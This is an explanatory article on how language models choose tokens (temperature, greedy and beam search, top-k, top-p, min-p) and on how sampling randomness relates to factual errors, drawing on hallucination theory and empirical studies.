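# Decoding randomness in language models: factual reliability and varied conversation

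## How does a language model choose its words, and where does chance enter?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to estimate which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. At any point in a sentence, thousands of words could follow, and the model assigns each a probability. Some rule then has to pick one, and this step is called decoding. Most systems decode partly by chance, which is why a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

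A few numerical settings, the best known of which is temperature, control how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can change these settings freely, but several leading providers no longer let customers who use their models over the internet change them. Practitioners have long believed that the settings trade reliability against liveliness.

### From text to probabilities

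Models work in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score, called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so every probability is positive and they add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

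Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had", and the vocabulary contains only "toast", "eggs" and "soup", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.665 for "toast", 0.245 for "eggs" and 0.090 for "soup".

The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The standard loop never revises an earlier token. If the program picks "eggs", the network calculates every later probability from text that includes "eggs", so "bacon" may become likely where it would not have been after "soup".

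Chance enters when the program picks the next word. In principle, the text so far fully determines the scores, but small numerical differences in real computing systems can make answers vary a little even with all deliberate randomness switched off. To make a random pick, the program generates a number between 0 and 1 and looks up where it falls. In the breakfast example, anything below 0.665 means toast, anything from there to 0.910 means eggs, and the rest means soup. The "random" numbers come from a formula with a starting value called the seed, so a user who fixes the seed can in principle replay the same draws. In llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer, the server program uses a fresh random seed by default, according to Debian's manual page *llama-server*.

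### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the three logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 the logits halve and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, so soup is drawn nearly one time in five, compared with about one in sixty at T = 0.5.

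It helps to divide one token's probability by another's. The sum cancels, which leaves

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

so the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits and on T. Toast leads eggs by one point. That makes the odds about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. The ranking never changes: no temperature, however high, makes soup likelier than toast. As T approaches zero the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit all three approach one third. Nobody can divide by zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top token every time.

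Temperature affects a whole text more than a single token, because the model draws again for each token. If ten steps in a row had the breakfast probabilities, the chance of getting the top token all ten times would be about 24% at T = 0.5, under 2% at T = 1 and about 0.1% at T = 2. In practice, one token has nearly all the probability at many steps, and a moderate temperature changes little there.

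The term "temperature" comes from physics. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network of simple on/off units in which each overall arrangement had an "energy", with low energy for good solutions. A network that only moved to lower energy got stuck in mediocre solutions, so they added noise. Each unit switched on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE was the difference in energy between off and on, and T was "a parameter that acts like temperature". At a high T, small differences in energy had little effect and the network moved freely between states, while at a low T it had a strong bias toward the best states. Replacing the energy difference with the difference between two logits gives the softmax for two options. Ackley and colleagues recommended starting at a high temperature and cooling gradually, as in annealing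 metal, whereas a chatbot's temperature normally stays fixed throughout a reply.

### Decoding without a draw

Greedy decoding, which is what people usually mean by "temperature zero", takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it always picks "toast".

Greedy decoding can choose a likely first word that leads to unlikely sentences. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the most probable partial texts, with the number, or width, set by the user. With a width of two, the program extends both texts with every possible token at each step, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the best two results. At the end it returns the text with the highest probability. For example, many continuations might be about equally plausible after "toast", the best of them at 0.30, while one continuation after "eggs" has 0.95. The toast path then scores 0.665 × 0.30,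 or about 0.20, and the eggs path 0.245 × 0.95, or about 0.23. Beam search therefore returns the eggs path, whereas greedy decoding would have chosen "toast" at the first step.

Beam search suits translation, where the source text allows little variation in the output. In open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text tends to produce repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports this result for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Jurafsky and Martin still warn of the same problem with greedy decoding.

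### Decoding with a draw

Pure sampling, the simplest random method, draws each token according to the model's own probabilities, without changing the temperature or excluding any token. The idea of generating text this way goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948, decades before models were good enough to make it useful.

Under pure sampling, each improbable token is rarely drawn, but there are tens of thousands of them, so together they can come up often. If 50,000 tokens each had a probability of one in a million, about one draw in twenty would produce one of them, or about five in a paragraph of a hundred tokens. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens for the incoherent text that GPT-2 produced under pure sampling. Lowering the temperature makes these tokens less likely but still possible. With truncation, the program excludes some tokens entirely, rescales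 the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then draws. The main truncation methods differ in how they set the cutoff.

**Top-k** keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the program excludes soup and rescales the probabilities of toast and eggs from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269. (The 1985 formula also gives 0.731 for an energy gap of 1 at a temperature of 1.) Fan, Lewis and Dauphin popularized the method in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018). At Facebook, they trained a story-writing system on about 300,000 human-written stories and drew each word from the ten most likely. They had found that beam search returned common phrases and repetitive text from the training stories, while fully random sampling let in very unlikely words. The model's training had included no such mistakes, so it continued badly after them.

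A fixed k suits some steps better than others. After "She put on her" there may be a hundred reasonable words, and a k of ten discards most of them. The same k admits nine bad candidates after "the United States of", where there is hardly more than one reasonable word, and rescaling then raises their probabilities slightly. Holtzman and colleagues raised this objection and proposed **nucleus sampling**, or **top-p**. The program sorts the tokens from most to least likely and keeps them in that order until their combined probability reaches p. In the breakfast example with p = 0.9, toast alone gives 0.665 and adding eggs brings the total to 0.910, so top-p keeps those two tokens, again with rescaled probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The number of tokens kept changes from step to step. In GPT-2 it was usually between one and a thousand.

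The 0.9 in p = 0.9 refers to the model's own probability estimates, which can be off, so the right word is not necessarily in the set nine times out of ten. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, checked how often the top-p set contained the actual next word in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, using OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The set contained it less often than p implied, and the models were most overconfident at the steps where they were most certain. The gap may be quite different in current models, but p is not a guarantee for any model whose probabilities are not well calibrated.

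**Min-p** excludes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's probability, then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat* and suggested a fraction of 0.05 to 0.1. In the example, a fraction of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.0665. Soup has a probability of 0.090, so min-p keeps all three tokens, whereas top-p kept two. The threshold is high when the model gives one token most of the probability, so few tokens pass, and it falls when the probability is spread over more tokens.

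Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence that defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, that fell to 34.4%, and odd candidates such as "water" and "moisture" had around 3% each. Top-p at this temperature raised "light" only to 38.2%, because it still included the odd candidates. Min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

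### How temperature and truncation interact

The rainbow example already shows temperature and truncation working on each other. The breakfast example makes it easy to see how, if the program applies temperature first and truncates afterwards:

| T | toast | eggs | soup | top-k (k = 2) keeps | top-p (p = 0.9) keeps | min-p (0.1) keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2 tokens | 2 tokens | 2 tokens |
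| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2 tokens | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 3 tokens |

Temperature doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because it never changes their ranking. It can change which tokens top-p keeps. At T = 2, toast and eggs together reach only 0.813, so top-p has to add soup back to reach 0.9. Temperature also affects min-p. With a fraction of 0.1, the odds formula implies that a token survives if its logit is within 2.3 × T points of the highest one, so doubling the temperature doubles that distance.

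The effect can be much larger than a three-token vocabulary shows. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each method kept in ten open-weight models (models whose developers publish the parameters). Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1. At high temperature, top-p therefore hardly truncates at all, so users cannot rely on it to exclude unlikely tokens.

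The results can change if the program truncates before it applies temperature. At T = 2 and p = 0.9, a program that applies temperature first keeps all three tokens and picks soup 18.6% of the time. A program that applies top-p first removes soup based on the original probabilities, then flattens the rest to 0.622 for toast and 0.378 for eggs. Below T = 1, truncating first can keep more tokens instead of fewer. At T = 0.5 and p = 0.85, applying temperature first raises toast to 0.867, which exceeds p, so the program always picks toast. Truncating first keeps eggs, which the program then picks about 12% of the time.

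Both orders are in wide use. According to Roush and colleagues, three of the main programs for running open-weight models, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. Penalties on repeated words, another common setting, lower the scores of tokens already in the text, and their position also varies. llama.cpp puts them at the start of its sequence, while *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of another engine, lists them at the end. Users often combine several truncation rules without knowing it. Debian gives llama.cpp's defaults as a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, all active together, so a token has to pass all three truncation rules.

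How much the order matters depends on the temperature. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested top-p and min-p in both orders on seven open-weight models, using school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Most defaults are in or near that range. La Rosa lists 0.6 for a Llama 3.1 model, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reference pages. Mistral is an exception, suggesting 0.15 for some of its models. The order therefore matters mainly to people who set the temperature well above 1 or compare results across programs.

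A more recent rule, **top-nσ**, avoids the problem by working on the logits. It keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature, whether temperature is applied before or after it.

### What the settings might affect

People who discuss these settings often speak of "quality" or "hallucination" in general, which runs together several outcomes that can move independently.

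A factual error is a false statement about the world. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has made one.

A model's output is faithful if it agrees with a document the model was given. If a company's report gives its profit as 4 million euros and the model's summary gives it as 14 million, the summary is unfaithful. If the report's figure is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error, and silently correcting it would make the summary true but unfaithful.

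Consistency is how much repeated answers to one question agree in meaning. Ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are consistent if they all name Canberra, even if some are one word and others a paragraph, and they are also consistent if they all wrongly name Sydney.

Diversity is how much separate outputs for the same prompt differ, in wording or in content. If the prompt asks for five short stories, five different plots are diverse in content, while five stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper, written in different sentences, are diverse only in wording. The lighthouse stories would score high on a count of distinct words, but a reader might well find them monotonous.

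When a question has a single right answer, a model can vary its wording and still be consistent, but it can't vary the content of its answer. A random draw between "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" changes only the wording, while a draw between "Canberra" and "Sydney" changes the answer. Temperature acts on both draws in the same way because its formula operates on logits and has no term for meaning.

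The supposed tradeoff is that more randomness makes a language model's replies more interesting but less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues open their paper with a version of this, a trade-off between creativity and coherence. Coherence is not the same as truth, though. Fluent text can be false, and a reply that dissolves into gibberish may state nothing false, so La Rosa counts replies that reach a wrong answer separately from replies that never reach one.

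A chatbot developer faces a significant tradeoff between factual reliability and variety only if four conditions hold. Raising the temperature must add factual errors at the settings people use. It must also make replies differ in content, not only in phrasing. Users must notice the difference and like it. Finally, there must be no decoding method that provides the same variety without the errors.

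## How can a random choice of words produce a false statement?

Whether a higher temperature adds factual errors depends on where the model ranks the true answer. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the most likely candidate is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 78%, and raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance to 52%.

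Now suppose the candidate with probability 0.6 is wrong and the correct answer has probability 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 20%, and greedy decoding cuts it to zero. A high temperature helps only a little, raising the chance to 33% at T = 1.5. The correct answer can never become likelier than the wrong one, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. With a full vocabulary, the gain could disappear, since thousands of irrelevant tokens would also become likelier.

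Most question sets contain both kinds. The last column below assumes that the correct answer comes first on 70% of questions and second on the other 30%.

| Setting | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer ranked second | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| T = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 61% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| T = 1.5 | 52% | 33% | 46% |

With these probabilities, greedy decoding scores higher than sampling at T = 1 if the correct answer is the most probable one on more than three sevenths of the questions (about 43%). The share could be lower for a set of trick questions about popular misconceptions, and sampling would then score higher.

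If a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, sampling can't be more accurate on average than greedy decoding. Sampling at T = 1 picks candidate i with probability p_i, and that candidate is correct with probability p_i, so the expected accuracy is Σ p_i². This sum is never larger than the largest p_i, which is the accuracy of greedy decoding. For the three candidates above, sampling is right 46% of the time and greedy decoding 60%. Sampling is therefore more accurate only where a model is overconfident in wrong answers.

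### Answers with many facts

A short biography might contain twenty tokens that decide whether it is true, such as years, places and surnames. If each is right with probability 0.98 at temperature T = 1, all twenty are right with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Suppose the remaining 0.02 at each step belongs to a single wrong token. At T = 0.5, each token is then right 99.96% of the time and the whole biography 99% of the time. At T = 1.5, the figures are 93% and 24%, so losing five percentage points of accuracy on each token removes almost two thirds of the fully correct biographies.

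The results change if the model ranks a wrong token first at just one of the twenty steps and gives the correct token a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding then never produces a flawless biography, while sampling at T = 1 produces one about 20% of the time. But sampling makes an average of 1.08 errors per biography, compared with exactly one for greedy decoding. Sampling would therefore do better on a test that counts flawless biographies but slightly worse on one that counts false facts.

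Greedy decoding can miss a correct answer even when that answer is the most likely as a whole, as with the eggs path in the breakfast example. Suppose the question is who founded a village school, and the correct answer is Mary Clark. The model gives complete answers probabilities of 0.40 for Mary Clark, 0.25 for John Abbott, 0.20 for John Baker and 0.15 for John Cole. The first token is therefore "John" with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks "John" and then "Abbott", an answer with a probability of only 0.25. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also reduces the chance of "Mary", from 0.40 to 0.31. Different phrasings of one answer can split its probability in the same way.

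Beam search with a width of two would find Mary Clark. Sampling many complete answers and taking the most common one, a method discussed in a later section, would usually find her too.

### How one error leads to others

The calculation for the biography treated the twenty tokens as independent, which they aren't. Once the program has picked "John", the dates and career that follow tend to fit him.

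Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect in GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT. (A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood in a model's output.) They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of questions and GPT-4 on 17%, and each wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Tested this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

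Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so bad luck in sampling did not cause these errors. Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. They attribute the errors to the models giving an answer in their first token, because a network of this kind cannot test whether a large number is prime in the computation behind a single token. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models made no errors on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Developers now train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps without being prompted, so committing to an answer too early should be less of a problem for them. The steps can still contain errors. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, and then relied on the one that did not exist.

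*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations, in which false words already in the context strengthen the link to further false ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in newer open-weight models by checking individual claims in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

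The title overstates the case against large models, because the larger of those two models was less likely to make an unsupported claim whether or not the previous claim was supported. After a supported claim, the chance was 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the smaller model. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 0.5 and 0.8 after an unsupported claim. Unsupported claims also became more common toward the end of an answer. On one of the three sets of prompts, a fitted curve put their share at 11% at the start and about 28% at the end for the largest Qwen3 model, compared with 63% and 72% for the smallest.

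Errors could cluster because some topics are obscure, or because answers start with the best-known facts. To reduce the effect of obscure topics, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. In an experiment, a stronger model ran alongside the answering model, and the program adjusted the answering model's token probabilities where the two models' predictions differed most. Making this adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. This suggests that what happens at decoding after a first error affects whether another follows, although the adjustment used information from a stronger model, which a change of temperature can't supply.

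### Errors that sampling did not cause

In the examples so far, the model gave the true answer a substantial probability. It can't do this for many facts because the training data do not contain them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a minimum error rate for such cases in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model reproduces this proportion, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will also be missing from the training data. The model has no information about which of these are true,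 and only about one in 365 is, so nearly all of them are false.

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Their bound is the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and some correction terms. In the version that holds with 99% probability, one correction term is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. For birthdays that term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the guarantee useless for them, though the reasoning still applies.

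Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tightened the bound and allowed for prompts and "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, with s = 0.20, E = 364, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%.

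They derived this from a more general result, which covers errors of any kind by linking generation to classification. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn evenly. Use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

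error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones will generate false ones. The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, and the model generates that error with more than twice this probability. Each valid statement that the classifier rejects adds half of that statement's true probability. The total true probability of the rejected statements equals the probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold, to within δ. Valid statements below the threshold have a combined model probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

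Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in training data. They also point out that writing one token at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of error, since any probability distribution over whole documents is equivalent to a series of next-token distributions. Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

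In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. Deliberately making the model less calibrated, by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, halved hallucination in some cases. However, the theory counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it (*Innovation*, 2026), so a true statement that never appears in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

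Decoding could reduce errors without contradicting the theory. The bound applies to text generated from calibrated probabilities, and any temperature other than 1 generally distorts those probabilities. At low temperatures δ can be large, which makes the bound weak.

But a lower temperature can't supply a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the day first), but the real date is in autumn. If a model has no information about a birthday, its most likely date is as much of a guess as a random one, and greedy decoding would give the same wrong date every time.

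Temperature matters more if the model might decline to answer. Suppose it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and spreads the other 0.90 evenly over the 31 days that could begin a date, at 0.029 each. The model declines 10% of the time at T = 1, 28% of the time at T = 0.5, and always under greedy decoding. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 instead, the model always names a date under greedy decoding, because each day is then more likely, at 0.032.

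The probability that a model assigns to "I don't know" depends largely on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests lower that probability. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

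They also reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would make no errors, though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of ordinary text. Another argument for inevitability comes from computability theory, which shows that no program can answer every possible question correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that conclusion but argues that hallucinations can be made rare enough to have little practical importance.

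### Validity and breadth

In a separate line of theory, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for many kinds of language, a model can't both avoid false statements and produce the full range of true ones. This sounds much like the supposed tradeoff between reliability and variety.

Here, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and sees random examples from one of them, the true language. Its output is valid if every string it could produce is new and belongs to the true language. It has breadth if it could produce every unseen string in the true language. The question is whether the probability of achieving both validity and breadth tends to 1 as the number of examples grows without limit.

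In a hypothetical library, each code consists of a shelf number and an item number. Item numbers go on forever, and the number of shelves may be finite or infinite. A learner has seen a million valid codes, and the highest shelf so far is 40. If it allows codes for shelf 41, it may produce invalid ones, but if it doesn't, it may leave out valid ones. A learner that keeps to the shelves it has seen will eventually be right about any finite library, but it will never cover the infinite one. A learner that assumes infinitely many shelves will be wrong about every finite library. Seeing more valid codes can't settle which kind of library it is, because valid codes alone can't show that a shelf doesn't exist.

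In technical terms, the collection of languages is not identifiable in the limit, meaning that no method is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right language. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that validity and breadth are incompatible for every such collection, which includes most interesting ones. A generator with both properties could produce exactly the right strings, so checking which strings it could produce would identify the language, which contradicts the assumption that it is not identifiable. The check requires a program that can decide whether a given string is a possible output, and they proved that one exists for any generator that writes token by token, including language models.

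The result also assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. If it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). In the library example, a single label marking shelf 41 as nonexistent would settle the question. Post-training often includes feedback on bad answers, and Kalavasis and colleagues cite their theorem as a reason to use such feedback.

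Later work shows how much depends on the definition of breadth. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, describe the prediction that generators must collapse to a tiny part of the language as perhaps "increasingly out of step with empirical reality". They build on a definition in which strings are ranked by plausibility and breadth is the fraction of valid strings, counting down from the top, that the generator eventually produces. By that measure, a generator can cover half of any language in a countable collection while making only finitely many errors. Half is the maximum because the examples may use up the other half.

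Ganju and colleagues then added deadlines, so that more plausible strings had to appear earlier. For some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors now covers almost nothing. If errors may continue at a rate that shrinks toward zero, it can again cover half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. Allowing a few errors increases breadth in this setting, but not in every setting. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) constructed uncountable collections for which the achievable breadth has a fixed ceiling however many errors the generator may make.

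None of this shows how many more errors a chatbot makes for a given gain in variety when its temperature rises. The 2024 theorem concerns which strings a model can produce, and temperature changes only how often it produces them. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation a chatbot can produce the same strings at T = 0.2 as at T = 2. By the theorem's definitions, it has breadth but not validity at both settings, even if it almost never makes an error at T = 0.2. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how much of a language a model must miss if it may make errors at a given rate.

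Truncation and greedy decoding exclude strings by probability, which does not guarantee truth. Greedy decoding produces only one reply to each prompt, so it loses nearly all variety, and that reply is still false whenever the tokens the model ranks first form a false answer.

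## How much do factual errors rise with temperature?

On factual questions, recent models usually lose no more than one or two percentage points of accuracy between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1. Above 1, accuracy falls steeply at a point that varies by model. The largest effect at ordinary settings was in a 2022 experiment on open-ended text, where random sampling raised the largest model's rate of unsupported names by 60%.

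### Open-ended text

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) introduces FactualityPrompts, a test with about 16,000 openings for a model to continue. Some openings are true, such as one that names shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer, and others are false. The paper compares greedy decoding with top-p at 0.9 in five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. None of the models had gone through post-training, so they continued whatever text they received.

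Open-ended text is hard to check because it can be about anything. Lee and colleagues checked it against Wikipedia using two measures. The entity error rate is the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the continuations that do not appear in the Wikipedia article on the prompt's subject. If a model names five entities and the article mentions four of them, the rate is 20%. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that the most relevant Wikipedia sentences imply, as judged by a separate model trained for this task. Continuations that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts do not count toward this share.

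Both measures can count a true statement as an error when the article they check against omits it, such as a school that a politician attended. One of the researchers therefore checked 200 continuations by hand. These judgments correlated at 0.81 with the entailment measure and −0.77 with the entity error rate. The correlations dropped to 0.47 and −0.46 when the judgments came from a majority vote of this researcher and two paid annotators. The measures are probably good enough to compare two settings over thousands of continuations, but not to judge a single continuation.

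For true prompts, the results were:

| Parameters | Entity errors, greedy | Entity errors, top-p | Entailed, greedy | Entailed, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 7.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 11.8% |

Top-p sampling raised the entity error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points over greedy decoding at every model size. Larger models made fewer errors with greedy decoding, so the relative increase grew from 31% in the smallest model to 60% in the largest. The model with 8.3 billion parameters made fewer errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times its size made with top-p. False prompts led to more errors under both methods, but the gap between the methods was about the same. In the largest model, the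 error rate on false prompts was 28.0% with greedy decoding and 40.5% with top-p.

Greedy decoding made the text very repetitive. After the lung cancer prompt, the largest model kept repeating a sentence about the number of Americans diagnosed each year. About 16% of its greedy continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.1% under top-p. This may explain part of the gap in errors, because a model that repeats itself has fewer chances to name people and places that the article doesn't mention.

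Greedy decoding also left a fifth of the largest model's entities unsupported. In some of these errors, the model confused similar names. In one case, it credited the novel a film was based on to a different author of similar books.

Similar measurements of long, open-ended text from post-trained models are scarce. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote descriptions of molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and their factual consistency fell as the temperature rose, as in the 2022 result. But when researchers gave the descriptions to models as an aid in drug-discovery tasks, the models' accuracy varied by no more than 3% across the temperatures.

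### Questions answered from memory

Temperature has had much smaller effects on short answers. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ten existing tests in subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics. All nine models answered the same 100 questions, and GPT-3.5 also answered a set of 1,000. The models answered each question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

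Renze and Guven found no statistically significant effect of temperature on average accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on the larger set, chance alone would produce differences as big as those they observed about 40% of the time. The 100 medical questions in that set showed even less sign of an effect. The statistical analysis detected a difference on two of the ten tests, one in law and one in mathematics, but average scores stayed similar and Renze and Guven traced the difference to the spread of scores. At T = 0, a model's ten answers to a question are nearly always all right or all wrong, while at higher temperatures they are more mixed.

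This experiment could easily have missed a drop of one or two points. When a model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, the standard error of its average over 100 questions can be nearly five percentage points. The statistical test also treated the scores at different temperatures as if they came from separate sets of questions, which makes a small shift harder to detect. Most of the models' scores did fall slightly as the temperature rose.

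*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a more sensitive comparison, which paired each question's results at T = 0 and T = 1. Four recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, answered 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, and a stronger model graded the answers. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model, well within chance variation. Qwen3.6-35B gave complete answers to 15.8% of the questions at T = 0 and 16.0% at T = 1. A model that scores this low has little accuracy to lose, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change its score.

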